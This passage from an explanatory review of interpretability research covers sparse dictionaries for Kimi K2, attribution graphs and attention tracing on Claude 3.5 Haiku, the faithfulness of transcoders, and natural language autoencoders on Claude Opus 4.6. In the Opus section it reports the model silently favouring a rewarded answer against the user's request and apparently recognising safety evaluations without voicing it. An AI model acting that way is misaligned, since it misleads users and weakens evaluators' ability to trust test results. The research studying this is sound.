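2. It copies the residual stream after the MLP's contribution, at a point where the eight GPUs have already merged their partial results.
3. The copy goes into spare GPU memory, so that the model can carry on with the next layer.
4. One background process moves the copy to ordinary memory, and another sorts it back into documents, attaches each vector to its token, compresses everything and writes it to disk.

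Goodfire reported 14,000 tokens per second on a node of eight GPUs. With ten nodes, the time is

3,000,000,000 / (10 × 14,000) ≈ 21,400 seconds,

or about six hours. At 100 tokens per second, the rate Goodfire uses as an example of a naive run, the same job would take 30 million seconds, or 347 days. The post rounds this up to "over a year". It also estimates that a more naive approach on the same ten nodes would take "closer to a week", which implies about 500 tokens per second on each node. The improvement is therefore 140-fold by one baseline and about 28-fold by the other, and the second is fairer because it uses the same hardware.

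Collecting the activations took far less compute and storage than Gemma Scope. It used 480 GPU-hours, which would cost about $1,400 at $3 per GPU-hour. The compressed activations took up about 33 terabytes, or 11 kilobytes per token, while Gemma Scope stored almost 700 times as much in total. Kimi K2 activates only 32 billion parameters at a time, according to AIwire's *China's Moonshot AI Releases Trillion Parameter Model Kimi K2* (2025). At two operations per active parameter per token, processing 3 billion tokens takes about 2 × 10²⁰ operations, roughly 1/300 of Gemma Scope's total. These figures leave out training the dictionary, whose size the post doesn't give. Most of the cost was probably the engineers' time.

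Goodfire then trained a sparse autoencoder, displayed some of its features and used them to steer the model's chain of thought while it wrote code. Two Goodfire staff demonstrated this live in Latent Space's *The First Mechanistic Interpretability Frontier Lab*, a podcast episode from the same month. They had labeled the features using language models. When they switched on a feature for "Gen-Z slang" at several layers, the model could still use tools.

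### What the larger models added

Other groups have also trained dictionaries on every layer of a model. *Qwen-Scope* (2026) provides them for the residual stream at all layers of seven Alibaba models. The largest has 35 billion parameters and uses about 3 billion per token. The table compares it with the largest models in the other releases. R1's active parameter count comes from Raschka's list of open models, *active parameter ratio*.

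| Model | Date of dictionaries | Parameters | Used per token | Layers covered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 27B | July 2024 | 27 billion | 27 billion | 3 of 46 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | January 2025 | 70 billion | 70 billion | 1 of 80 |
| DeepSeek R1 | April 2025 | 671 billion | 37 billion | 1 of 61 |
| Gemma 3 27B | December 2025 | 27 billion | 27 billion | 62 of 62 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | February 2026 | 1 trillion | 32 billion | 1 of 61 |
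| Qwen3.5 35B | May 2026 | 35 billion | 3 billion | 40 of 40 |

Among models whose size has been published, Kimi K2 Thinking holds the record by total parameters. By parameters used per token, it ranks behind R1 and Llama 3.3 70B and only slightly ahead of the Gemma models. If the record required a dictionary at every layer, no model in the table with more than 35 billion parameters would qualify.

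The Kimi work reaches level 1 of the evidence scale for the features Goodfire displayed and level 2 for the few it steered. Goodfire did not trace how the model produces any behavior, such as writing a line of code or even using slang, and a dictionary for one layer could not show this anyway. Templeton and colleagues had reached the same two levels on Claude 3 Sonnet in 2024, and had tested their features more thoroughly. Better engineering raised the record among open models from 671 billion to a trillion parameters, but it did not produce a deeper explanation of any behavior.

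The engineering is still needed for any deeper analysis. Activation patching, probing and steering all require researchers to run the model while reading or changing its activations. Running a million prompts of 100 tokens each would take about 12 days at 100 tokens per second, but about two hours at 14,000 tokens per second. Goodfire used the same modified server for both harvesting and steering. Google DeepMind reported that the first Gemma Scope had helped researchers study hallucinations and identify secret information stored in a model.

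Even with freely available dictionaries, tracing a behavior in a large model takes far more resources than listing its concepts. The Gemma Scope 2 team warned that the resources needed for circuit work "can grow very large" for bigger models, and suggested that researchers use transcoders with 16,000 features instead of 262,000. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an October 2026 essay also from Goodfire, Cammarata argued that researchers can study the neurons of models with trillions of parameters directly, without dictionaries.

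## Attribution graphs on Claude 3.5 Haiku, 2025

A dictionary for one layer can show that a concept is present, but not how the model arrived at it or uses it next. In March 2025 Anthropic published two companion papers that traced these steps through every layer of a commercial model. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey et al., 2025) described the method, and *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) applied it to Claude 3.5 Haiku.

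Anthropic released Claude 3.5 Haiku in October 2024 as its lightweight production model, and it sold larger models at the time. The company has not published the size of Haiku or its other Claude models.

### Why researchers turned to transcoders

To trace a circuit, researchers need to know how features at one layer produce features at a later one. The MLPs in between make this difficult because a neuron's response to one feature depends on which other features are present, so an influence measured on one prompt may not hold on another.

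A transcoder avoids the problem by replacing the MLP, so researchers can calculate how strongly one feature drives another directly from the transcoder's parameters. *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (2024) tested transcoders on models with 120 million to 1.4 billion parameters and found them at least as sparse, faithful and readable as sparse autoencoders.

Ameisen and colleagues used cross-layer transcoders, in which a feature reads the residual stream at one layer and can contribute to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. For layer m,

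aₘ = JumpReLU(Eₘxₘ)

ŷₘ = D₁→ₘa₁ + D₂→ₘa₂ + … + Dₘ→ₘaₘ,

where xₘ is the residual stream, aₘ the feature strengths and ŷₘ the predicted MLP output. E and D are learned, and JumpReLU sets strengths below a threshold to zero. Training minimizes the squared error, added up over all layers, plus a sparsity penalty of

λ Σ tanh(c|dᵢ|aᵢ),

where dᵢ is all of feature i's output vectors joined end to end. The tanh function levels off, so a strong feature costs little more than a moderately strong one, which reduces the shrinkage that affected earlier autoencoders.

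The cross-layer design shortens the explanation when a model strengthens the same concept over several layers. On the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", ordinary per-layer transcoders gave a path of seven consecutive features that all represented Copenhagen. The cross-layer transcoder merged them into features at the first layer.

The largest transcoder for Haiku had 30 million features in total across all layers. About 235 were active on each token, and the normalized reconstruction error was 21.7%. Training used about 16 billion tokens. Ameisen and colleagues did not give the training cost for Haiku but estimated it for Google's open Gemma 2 models. A cross-layer transcoder with 2 million features for Gemma 2 2B would take about 210 hours on an H100 GPU, and one with 5 million features for Gemma 2 9B would take about 3,800 hours. At $3 an hour, training them would cost about $630 and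 $11,500.

### Building a graph for one prompt

An attribution graph covers a single prompt and a single output token. The researchers build it in eight steps.

1. Run the model on the prompt and record its activations.
2. Replace every MLP with the transcoder's features. The result is a replacement model.
3. Freeze the attention patterns, so that each head moves information between the same positions, with the same weights, as in the original run. Freeze the scaling factors that the model applies between layers too.
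4. At each layer and token, add an error term equal to the gap between the real MLP output and the transcoder's version.
5. Compute the direct influence of every active feature, input token and error term on every later feature and on the output.
6. Prune the graph, keeping the parts with the most influence on the output.
7. Group features that play the same role, and label the groups.
8. Change the groups in the real model and check whether the results match the graph.

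With the error terms added, the replacement model by construction gives exactly the same output as the real one on that prompt, so the match is no evidence that the explanation is right. Without the error terms or the frozen attention, the match is much looser. On a small 18-layer model that Ameisen and colleagues used for testing, the best replacement model chose the same next token on 50% of prompts. They had picked harder prompts, on which the original model was right but less than 80% confident.

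Freezing attention makes step 5 simple, because the input to each feature becomes a plain sum:

influence of s on t = (strength of s) × (weight from s to t).

Suppose a "say Austin" feature receives input from a Texas feature with strength 4 and weight 0.5, a "say a capital" feature with strength 3 and weight 1, and an error term that contributes −1. Its total input is 2 + 3 − 1 = 4, and the graph shows how much came from each source.

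Pruning has to count indirect influence as well. The researchers scale the influences on each feature so that their absolute values add up to 1, and put them in a matrix A. A² then holds the influence along two-step paths, A³ along three-step paths, and so on, and the total is

A + A² + A³ + … = (I − A)⁻¹ − I.

Pruning typically leaves about a tenth of the nodes and 1/500 of the connections, and loses about 20% of the explained behavior. A pruned graph can still have hundreds of nodes, so people group them by hand. None of the automatic clustering methods the researchers tried was good enough.

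In step 8, Lindsey and colleagues usually push a group of features to a negative multiple of their normal strength. They chose the labels and groups before seeing the results. But some results are guaranteed, because the procedure holds the MLP outputs fixed up to a chosen layer, so features before that layer must respond as the graph predicts. The researchers therefore gave the most weight to changes in what the model wrote.

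### From Dallas to Austin

Haiku completes "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". It could do this in two steps, by working out that Dallas is in Texas and then recalling the capital of Texas, or it could have memorized a link between Dallas and Austin.

In the attribution graph, features for Dallas activate features for Texas, and the word "capital" activates "say a capital" features. Both then activate features that promote "Austin". The graph also has a direct connection from Dallas to Austin. Lindsey and colleagues concluded that Haiku uses the two-step route alongside a shortcut, and tested the steps:

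| Change to Haiku's activations | Result |
|---|---|
| Suppress the Dallas features | The Texas features weaken, "say a capital" barely changes, and Haiku names other state capitals |
| Suppress the "capital" features | "Say a capital" weakens and the Texas features barely change |
| Suppress the "say a capital" features | Haiku gives answers that are not capitals |
| Replace the Texas features with California features | Haiku answers "Sacramento" |

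The researchers found the California features by building a second graph for the same sentence with "Oakland" in place of "Dallas". Replacing the Texas features with these is the best evidence for the two-step account, since a memorized link between Dallas and Austin would not yield the capital of California. Swapping in features for places that are not U.S. states also worked but sometimes took a larger change in the activations.

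Unlike the Kobe Bryant example on Claude 3 Sonnet, the Haiku graph also shows the order of the steps, at least for this prompt.

### Planning a rhyme

Lindsey and colleagues also had Haiku complete a rhyming couplet that began "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". Haiku's second line was "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". The researchers first guessed that Haiku, which writes one token at a time, would write the line without planning ahead and choose a rhyming word only when it reached the end.

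The graph for "rabbit" instead led back to the line break between the two lines. Features for the sound of "it" had activated features for "rabbit" and "habit" there, before Haiku had written any of the second line. Several experiments supported the idea that these features act as a plan:

- When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" features at the line break, Haiku wrote a different line that ended in "habit".
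- They suppressed both planned words and added "green", a feature from another poem, at each token in turn. This changed the final word only at the line break.
- The "rabbit" features also helped produce the word "like" earlier in the line, since "like a" leads naturally to a noun. With "rabbit" suppressed, Haiku chose a word there that suited "habit".
- In a random sample of 25 poems, they added the feature for "rabbit" or "green" at the planning position. Haiku ended the line with the added word 70% of the time. For example, after a first line about moonlight it had originally written "Illuminating the peaceful night", but with "green" added it wrote "Upon the meadow's verdant green".

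The researchers tested rhyme planning on 25 poems, which makes it one of the better-tested results in the paper. The tests show that Haiku can write toward a word chosen in advance, but not how often it does so unprompted. The researchers found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined. Either Haiku doesn't always plan, or the transcoder had no feature for some of the planned words. Researchers have since repeated the rhyme finding on a larger model, Claude Opus 4.6.

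### Sums, opposites and unknown names

Haiku adds 36 and 59 along two parallel routes. One estimates the rough size of the answer, and the other works out the last digit, using a feature that represents adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9. The two combine to give 95. When the researchers asked Haiku how it got the answer, it described the carry-the-1 method taught in schools, which it had not used.

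Suppressing the features for the final 6 made Haiku answer 98, as if it had added 9 and 9 in the last column. Suppressing the features for the final 9 made it answer 91, although adding 6 and 6 would have given 92. The 6-plus-9 feature was also active outside arithmetic problems. It was active in a table of astronomical observations, where Haiku was predicting the minute at which a measurement would end, and in a citation to volume 36 of a journal, where it helped predict the year 1995. Replacing it with a 9-plus-9 feature changed the predicted year to 1998.

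Haiku's circuits for finding the opposite of "small" overlapped in English, French and Chinese. Of 27 features that seemed to be multilingual, 20 were active on all three prompts. The researchers replaced the features for "opposite" with features for "synonym" that they had found using an English prompt, and Haiku gave synonyms in the right language each time. However, they had to use six times the normal strength, which makes this a less natural test than the Dallas swap.

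Haiku also has features that represent being unable to answer a question, which are active by default in conversations. Features for familiar names, such as Michael Jordan, suppress them. By altering these features, the researchers could make Haiku answer questions it lacked the knowledge to answer, or decline questions it could answer. They traced one real hallucination to this mechanism. A researcher's name activated the features for familiar names, which suppressed the default ones, but Haiku lacked knowledge of any paper by that person.

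Anthropic's August 2025 *Circuits Updates* describes a related circuit in a short case study. When told to be a preschool student, Haiku said it didn't know the square root of 27, although it normally answers correctly. Features for children and role-play had strengthened the "I don't know" features. When one of the role-play features was amplified to three times its normal strength, Haiku claimed to be five years old.

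### What the graphs leave out

Lindsey and colleagues estimated that attribution graphs gave them satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The published cases come from that quarter, and even these capture only a small fraction of what the model does. The method fails for several reasons:

- Frozen attention. The graph shows what information the heads moved but not why they attended where they did. In multiple-choice questions, that is the main thing a reader wants to know.
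- Error terms. When Haiku refused a request for malware written in garbled text, almost every node on the garbled words was an error term, so nobody could trace where the refusal came from.
- Inactive features. A graph shows only features that are active, but an answer may depend on a feature that something else has switched off, as with unknown names.
- Overly specific features. The researchers wrote twelve prompts that Haiku completes with "during", and no single feature was active on all twelve. Larger transcoders had even narrower features.

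Ameisen and colleagues also tested whether the replacement model responds to internal changes as the original does. They perturbed features in both models and compared the effects. One layer later, the effects pointed in similar directions, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8 (1 is a perfect match). The gap grew with every layer, and the predicted size of the effects could become badly wrong, more so with larger transcoders. Training a larger transcoder may therefore lower the reconstruction error without giving a more faithful account of long chains of steps.

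On the evidence scale, the Dallas and rhyme cases reach level 3 for the main steps, but not level 4. The researchers chose not to test whether their simplified diagrams can reproduce the behavior on their own, because the diagrams leave out uninteresting but necessary features, such as those that detect that a prompt is about math.

The main advantage of attribution graphs is speed. An experienced researcher could usually get the overall picture from a graph in an hour or two, plus time for follow-up experiments, whereas the Chinchilla analysis took many months. The same transcoder also works for any prompt. Outside researchers can use open-source software to build similar graphs for models of up to 14 billion parameters.

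### Why the heads attend where they do

In July 2025, Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, addressed the problem of frozen attention. A head's score for attending from one position to another, before the model converts scores into weights, is

score = q · Wk,

where q and k are the residual streams at the two positions and W is a matrix of learned numbers belonging to the head. If researchers write q and k as sums of features, the score becomes a sum over pairs of features, one from each position. The largest terms show which pairs drew the head's attention.

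The researchers had to work out which attention heads carried each connection in the graph. The number of possible paths through attention heads grows exponentially with the number of layers between two features. The researchers therefore dropped cross-layer transcoders and trained sparse autoencoders on the residual stream at every layer, so that each connection spans only one layer. With this change, influences through the MLPs were no longer linear, so a graph may hold only for the prompt it was built from.

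One test used a sentence about Aunt Sally that breaks off at a second "Aunt". The March method had shown only that Haiku answers "Sally" because "Sally" appeared earlier. The new method found that the relevant heads pair features for "Aunt" at the end of the sentence with a feature on "Sally" that marks it as the name of an aunt or uncle. Earlier heads had added that information by attending from a first name to the title before it. Olsson and colleagues had described this two-stage process for induction heads, and the new method also identified what the copied information means. When the researchers removed the aunt-or-uncle feature from the input to 3% to 10% of the heads, Haiku stopped saying "Sally" and offered other common names for aunts. They suspected that they had to alter so many heads because others compensate.

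Kamath and colleagues returned to multiple-choice questions, asking Haiku when World War II ended. A "correct answer" feature was active on "1945", and heads at the end of the prompt attended to it and retrieved the letter B. Suppressing this feature on the right answer and adding it to a wrong one changed Haiku's choice. These heads resemble Chinchilla's content gatherers, and the study also identifies the feature they attend to. Neither study explains how the model recognizes the correct answer. The Haiku graph suggests that features for 1945 and for the end of the war combine, but error terms hide the details.

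When Haiku is asked a yes-or-no question such as whether a banana is yellow, one set of attention heads attends from the color to "banana" if the two fit together, and another set attends if they clash. The researchers had expected Haiku to first recall the color of bananas and then compare, but they found no clear sign of this. Replacing "yellow" with "red" only in the input that guides these heads' attention changed Haiku's answer from yes to no. The same heads seem to check whether 18 + 5 = 23, so they may detect agreement in general, but the researchers had not established how far this extends.

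### Counting characters to end a line

*When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2026; first published in October 2025) traces how Haiku predicts line breaks in fixed-width text, which appears in many training documents. The model has to track how many characters are on the current line, infer the line width from earlier lines, and determine whether the next word will fit. Its input doesn't give character counts directly, because it consists of tokens rather than characters.

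One prompt has an implied line width of 50 characters. Its last line, "element with atomic number 13, also called", has 42. Adding a space and "aluminum" would bring it to 51, so Haiku starts a new line. If the line is about tin instead, adding a space and "tin" brings it to only 46, and Haiku writes "tin" on the same line.

The researchers first tried patching and probing without a graph, and made little progress because they were looking for quantities that Haiku doesn't represent cleanly. They then used an attribution graph to identify features for the position in the line, the line width, and the number of characters remaining. Ten features track the position. Each covers a range, such as 35 to 55 characters, and the ranges overlap, so the features' relative strengths give the position more precisely than any one feature does.

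Gurnee and colleagues then found a simpler description. They averaged the residual stream after the second layer at each count from 1 to 150. Six dimensions captured 95% of the variation, and in that space the 150 averages formed a twisting curve, so that moving along the curve means counting up. The other steps also have a geometric form:

1. Many attention heads each contribute part of the curve, because no single head can produce all of it.
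2. Other heads rotate the curve for the current count so that it lines up with the curve for the line width at a particular offset. Each head therefore responds most strongly when a certain number of characters remain.
3. The number remaining and the length of the next word lie along nearly perpendicular directions, so a single straight boundary separates "fits" from "doesn't fit".

To test the first part, the researchers deleted the six dimensions. Haiku's loss rose sharply when the next token was a line break and otherwise hardly changed. They also replaced the average for 42 characters with the average for other counts, which changed whether Haiku broke the line. The tests covered many texts wrapped at widths from 15 to 150 characters, so the study is much broader than a graph for one prompt. It is the most complete of the Haiku explanations, though the behavior is narrow and the model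 does it very well.

Gurnee and colleagues also wrote that feature dictionaries impose a "complexity tax" by breaking one smooth structure into many pieces. The geometric description avoids this complexity, but it takes a lot of researchers' time and works best when they already know which quantity they are looking for. It also may not generalize to other tasks. In *Geometry of Ordinal Representations in Language Models*, Bassi and Tomar looked for similar curves in three open models with 2 to 9 billion parameters. They found such curves when the model could read a quantity directly from its tokens, but messier structures when it had to combine information from several positions or work out meanings.

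### Wrong answers to harmful questions

The November issue of Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2025) examined a behavior closer to safety concerns. The researchers wrote 129 two-option multiple-choice questions, and Haiku answered all of them correctly. When they put a statement of harmful intent before each question, its accuracy fell to 48.1%, close to the 50% expected from guessing. Haiku could no longer pick the right answer, but it was not reliably picking the wrong one.

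Haiku still seemed to recognize the right answer. In 93% of cases, the "correct answer" feature was stronger on the right option than on the wrong one. But the heads that normally fetch the correct answer now attended about equally to both options. The researchers traced this to a "refuse and redirect" feature that is active at the end of the prompt. On ordinary text, this feature fires when Haiku declines a harmful request and suggests something else. Here it interacts with features that mark harmful content in the options, which pushes the heads' attention away from those options. For one such head, this interaction was 3.4 standard deviations below the average for random pairs of features.

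Steering the "refuse and redirect" feature downward restored accuracy to 93%. Steering only its effect on the attention of some middle-layer heads also worked, which is good evidence that the feature acts through them. Suppressing a harm feature on the correct answer did not reliably help, but strengthening it on the wrong answer raised accuracy to 81%. Harm detection may be spread over many features and layers, and some of the effect went through error terms.

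The result covers 129 questions rather than a single prompt, and the intervention reversed the behavior on nearly all of them. Anthropic described the result as preliminary. The base model, which had not yet been trained as an assistant, scored 100% with or without the harmful statement. The researchers did not know whether assistant training had created the mechanism or extended an existing one.

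### Does a transcoder learn the model's own method?

Attribution graphs trace computation through a transcoder, which is trained to match the MLPs' outputs but isn't required to use the same algorithm. The transcoder could therefore learn a different algorithm from the model's, just as two programs can sort a list identically in different ways. A researcher could then read the graph correctly and still be wrong about how the model works.

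Olah (2025), in *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*, published by Anthropic in August, produced this failure on purpose. Olah's network computes the absolute value of each number in its input, using

|x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x).

A transcoder trained on random inputs learned the same two pieces for each number. Olah then made one particular input, with 1s in the first three places and 0s elsewhere, appear 5% of the time. The transcoder learned an extra feature, with no counterpart in the original network, that detects this input and produces the whole answer at once. The sparsity penalty encourages such features because it is lower for one active feature than for three.

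Olah found that the false feature went away when he also trained the transcoder to respond to small changes in its input as the original layer does, though some other features were slightly distorted. His note, which he described as very preliminary, shows that the problem can occur, but not how often it does in Haiku's transcoder. He also pointed out that having to match the model after every layer limits how much a transcoder can differ from it, much as two sorting programs would probably be the same if they had to match at every step.

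Cross-layer transcoders may loosen that limit, because a feature at an early layer can supply the output of a much later one. In February 2026, *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* argued that their training rewards skipping steps. It starts with a hand-built network that takes four true-or-false inputs, a, b, c and d, and checks whether a differs from b and c differs from d. The network's first layer makes the two comparisons and its second layer combines them. Ordinary transcoders recovered both steps. A cross-layer transcoder matched the outputs perfectly but had no active features in the second layer. Eight features in the first layer acted as a lookup table and wrote the final answer directly.

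The reason is that the penalty depends on the length of all of a feature's output vectors joined together. This length grows with the square root of the number of layers, so a feature that writes equally to nine layers has a joined vector only three times as long as a feature that writes to one. Nine separate features would incur about nine times the penalty of one. The transcoder therefore lowers the penalty by using one early feature in place of several later ones.

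Evidence from real models fits this account but does not settle it. In GPT-2 small, the first layer of a cross-layer transcoder often had more than three times as many active features as later layers, while ordinary transcoders trained the same way had similar numbers in every layer. The two tools also gave different explanations of how Gemma 2 2B recites the MIT software license. With ordinary transcoders, general features for lists of present-tense verbs helped to predict the word "sell". Steering them changed "sell" to "selling", and similar steering worked on an invented license. The cross-layer transcoder had no such features, and its graph looked like pure memorization. The true circuit is unknown, so the cross-layer version could be right. The study's proposed remedy is to penalize each output vector separately, but a reader who had tried something similar on a Qwen 3 model reported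 little difference.

The objection casts more doubt on the direct connection from Dallas to Austin than on the Texas step. A transcoder that tends to skip steps would be more likely to hide the Texas step than to invent it, and the swap to California changed Haiku's own answer. The direct connection is less secure because a skipped step would look the same. Ameisen and colleagues had recognized a version of this problem. In the Copenhagen example, the ordinary transcoders showed features for Copenhagen and Denmark strengthening each other over several layers, which the cross-layer graph could not show.

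A direct check of the method is to apply it to a behavior researchers already understand. Goodfire's *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism* does this with GPT-2 small and the prompt "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17". In 2023, Hanna, Liu and Variengien had found MLP neurons that raise the scores of years after the starting year and lower the scores of earlier ones. Goodfire trained a cross-layer transcoder with about 590,000 features, built the graph, and then varied the starting year to see what the most influential features do.

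Many of the features were clearly relevant and tended to fire just before the larger number in a sequence. But together they fit the task less cleanly than the known neurons. The top feature for the answer "18" mostly promoted years above 60, almost regardless of the starting year, so it would promote 62 even after 1790. Another contributed only when the starting year was 11, and a third promoted small numbers, the opposite of what the task requires. Goodfire also found a feature that promotes even numbers after odd ones.

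Goodfire chose the features using one prompt and judged each one separately, so averaging over many prompts might give a cleaner circuit. The feature tied to 1711 resembles the memorized input in Olah's toy network. It could also be part of a general rule that the transcoder has split into many special cases. If so, the graph would be accurate but hard to read.

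## Reading the activations of Claude Opus 4.6, 2026

An attribution graph shows the steps behind an answer, but interpreting one takes a trained researcher. In 2026 Anthropic published two methods whose output anyone can read. One turns an activation into a few short passages of English, and the other into a ranked list of words. Anthropic used both on Claude Opus 4.6, which is larger than Claude 3.5 Haiku. The size of neither model has been published.

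### From activation to text and back

*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) introduced the first method, the natural language autoencoder (NLA), which uses three copies of the model being studied.

1. The target model stays frozen. It reads some text, and the researchers record its residual stream at one token, about two-thirds of the way through the layers.
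2. The verbalizer receives this activation in place of a word in its prompt and writes four or five short passages describing it.
3. The reconstructor, which has only the layers up to the recorded one, reads the passages and outputs a vector.

Training pushes the reconstructor's vector toward the original activation. The reconstructor learns by ordinary regression. The verbalizer learns by reinforcement learning, with a higher reward the closer the reconstruction comes. The researchers report the fraction of variance explained,

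FVE = 1 − E|h − ĥ|² / E|h − h̄|²,

where h is the activation, ĥ the reconstruction, h̄ the average activation, and E an average over many activations. The NLAs for Claude 3.5 Haiku, Haiku 4.5 and Opus 4.6 reached 0.6 to 0.8, with Opus 4.6 below the two smaller models throughout training.

The formula doesn't require the text to be readable, so the two networks could develop a private code. In some early runs, the verbalizer's text became garbled while the FVE rose. The researchers therefore first trained both networks on summaries that Claude Opus 4.5 had written, which gave an FVE of 0.3 to 0.4, and then penalized the verbalizer for drifting from that style. To check for a hidden code, they paraphrased the passages, shuffled them and translated them into French. The FVE fell only slightly each time. Another problem is that the summaries were guesses, because the prompt had asked Opus 4.5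 what a language model "must be 'thinking about'" as it read. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledged that this introduces unknown biases.

The method also takes a lot of compute. For Google's Gemma 3 27B, the reinforcement learning took a day and a half on 16 H100 GPUs, or 576 GPU-hours, which would cost about $1,700 at $3 per GPU-hour. The verbalizer generates about 500 tokens per activation, so covering a 10,000-token transcript takes five million tokens. The researchers consider it impractical to cover longer transcripts in full.

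### The same couplet on a larger model

Lindsey and colleagues showed that Haiku picks a rhyme before it writes the second line of a couplet about a carrot. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave Opus 4.6 the same first line, which allows a rare controlled comparison of the same behavior in a smaller and a larger model. At the line break, before Opus wrote the second line, the verbalizer's text repeatedly mentioned a rabbit.

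To test whether this reflected a plan, they changed "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese" in the text. The reconstructor turned the original and edited versions into vectors, and the researchers added the difference, Δ, to Opus's own activation h at the line break:

h → h + α|h| Δ/|Δ|,

where α sets the strength. At α = 0.5 and above, Opus stopped ending the line with "rabbit", and "mouse" and "house" became the most common endings. One new line was "His hunger was like a ferocious mouse". The researchers put the success rate at roughly 50%, since some completions were incoherent, such as "that of a mouse in a house of a cat".

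| Question | Attribution graphs, Haiku | NLA, Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Where does the planned word appear? | At the line break | At the line break |
| What put it there? | Features for the sound of "it" | Not shown |
| How does it shape the rest of the line? | It helps to produce earlier words, such as "like" | Not shown |
| Does changing it change the rhyme? | Yes, in 70% of cases across 25 poems | Yes, about half the time, on one couplet |

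The NLA reads one layer, so it can reveal the plan but not how earlier layers built it or how later ones used it. Choosing the layer also takes some knowledge of the mechanism. When the researchers replaced Opus's activation outright with the reconstruction of the edited text, the rhyme did not change. The same replacement worked consistently on Haiku 3.5, for which they had trained the NLA at the layer where Lindsey and colleagues had located the planning.

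The edited text contained the word "mouse", so the added vector might just have made Opus more likely to write it. A second experiment avoids this problem. The prompt included a formula that rewarded even numbers, while the user asked for an odd one. Opus almost always answered with an even number and never mentioned the reward. When the researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the verbalizer's text and steered with the difference, odd answers became much more common than when they steered in a random direction. The edit didn't include a number, so it must have affected something before the choice of answer.

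Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, accept that the state affects the choice but doubt that it is a belief about rewards. They argue that the added vector might work like an extra line in the prompt, or that the state might be a disposition toward a particular output. The behavior also varied with small details of the prompt, and the researchers could not reproduce it on Anthropic's public service. Both experiments, one on a single couplet and the other on a single artificial prompt, reach level 2 of the evidence scale.

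### Checking for invented details

The verbalizer often writes things that are false. Its text about the couplet included the phrase "Wearing my white jacket", which appears nowhere in the prompt. On a passage about Korean historical records, it named a particular source that the passage never mentions. The researchers have several ways to judge which claims to trust:

- They compare claims about the prompt with the prompt itself. General themes are right more often than names and quotations.
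- They run the NLA on the last ten tokens of a text. Claims that recur across tokens are more likely to be true.
- They delete one claim at a time and reconstruct the activation again. Deleting true claims hurts the reconstruction more than deleting false ones, but the results for individual passages are noisy.

These checks cover only claims about the text the model is reading. Researchers most want to make claims about the model's reasoning, which cannot be checked directly. The share of false claims also stayed roughly flat during training. Anthropic's public summary, *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), advises reading the output for themes and confirming findings by other methods.

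Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, reduced the number of false claims made by NLAs for Qwen3-8B, an open-weight model. For the last 50 training steps, they used another model to reward statements it could verify and penalize those it could disprove. Doing this throughout training made the text vague, since vague statements are seldom wrong.

### Why Opus answered in Russian

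Early versions of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in another language. In one case, the user mentioned vodka and Opus replied in Russian. The NLA's text had mentioned Russian before the word "vodka" appeared, and Opus still replied in Russian when the researchers changed "vodka" to "champagne". They examined five such transcripts, with replies in Russian, Chinese, Korean, Arabic and Spanish. In each, the NLA's text mentioned the eventual language well before Opus used it, and rarely mentioned other foreign languages.

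Opus seemed to treat these users as native speakers of another language. Because this began before any plausible cue appeared, the researchers suspected faulty training data, in which someone had translated the prompts into English but left the answers in the original language. They searched for such data and found it.

This is probably the most useful result in the study, and it doesn't depend on trusting any one sentence from the verbalizer. But it explains where the behavior came from, not which parts of Opus infer the user's language or how that inference changes the reply, so the evidence about the mechanism is level 1.

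The researchers also used NLAs to look for signs that Opus recognizes safety tests without saying so. They sampled 50 tokens from each transcript and counted the transcript if the NLA's text for any of them referred to a test. The share of transcripts counted was above 5% on 10 of 16 evaluations, and on seven of those Opus never voiced suspicion. Rewriting the prompts to be more realistic tended to lower the share, and steering Opus toward or away from awareness of tests raised or lowered it as expected. Šekrst and Geld object that a state that tracks only artificial wording or benchmark formatting would respond the same way.

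### The Jacobian lens

In July 2026, Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, introduced the second method. Gurnee had also led the study of line breaks in Haiku. The Jacobian lens identifies the words that an activation makes the model more likely to say, either immediately or later. For each layer ℓ, the researchers compute

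J = E[∂h(final, t′) / ∂h(ℓ, t)],

where h(ℓ, t) is the residual stream at layer ℓ and token t, and h(final, t′) is the residual stream at the last layer, at the same token or a later one. The derivative measures how much a small change in the first vector alters the second. E is an average over positions and 1,000 prompts, which removes effects specific to one context and leaves a single matrix per layer. To read an activation, researchers multiply it by J and then let the model turn the result into word scores as it does at its last layer:

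lens(h) = softmax(W · norm(Jh)),

where W is the matrix that produces the logits. Without J, this is the older logit lens, which treats a middle layer as if it were the last.

The main model was Claude Sonnet 4.5. Key experiments were repeated on Haiku 4.5 and Opus 4.5, and some on Opus 4.6. In the middle layers, the top words often named things that were in neither the prompt nor the answer. For example, they included "spider" for the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". Swapping the vector for "spider" with the one for "ant" changed the answer from 8 to 6. Across 50 prompts with a hidden step like this, such swaps produced the answer that fit the new word 54% of the time on Haiku 4.5 and 70% on both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

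The lens also showed that after "The soldier marched into the night," Sonnet had planned the rhyme "fight", and its line ended with "the coming fight". Swapping in "light" as the planned word changed the ending to "morning light", so the planned word had influenced the word before it, as "rabbit" had influenced "like" in Haiku.

### A small set of words that carries the reasoning

Only about 25 of the lens's vectors are clearly active at a time, and together they account for at most 10% of the variance in the activations. Gurnee and colleagues call this part of the activation the J-space. An NLA is meant to describe as much of the activation as possible, while the lens leaves most of it out.

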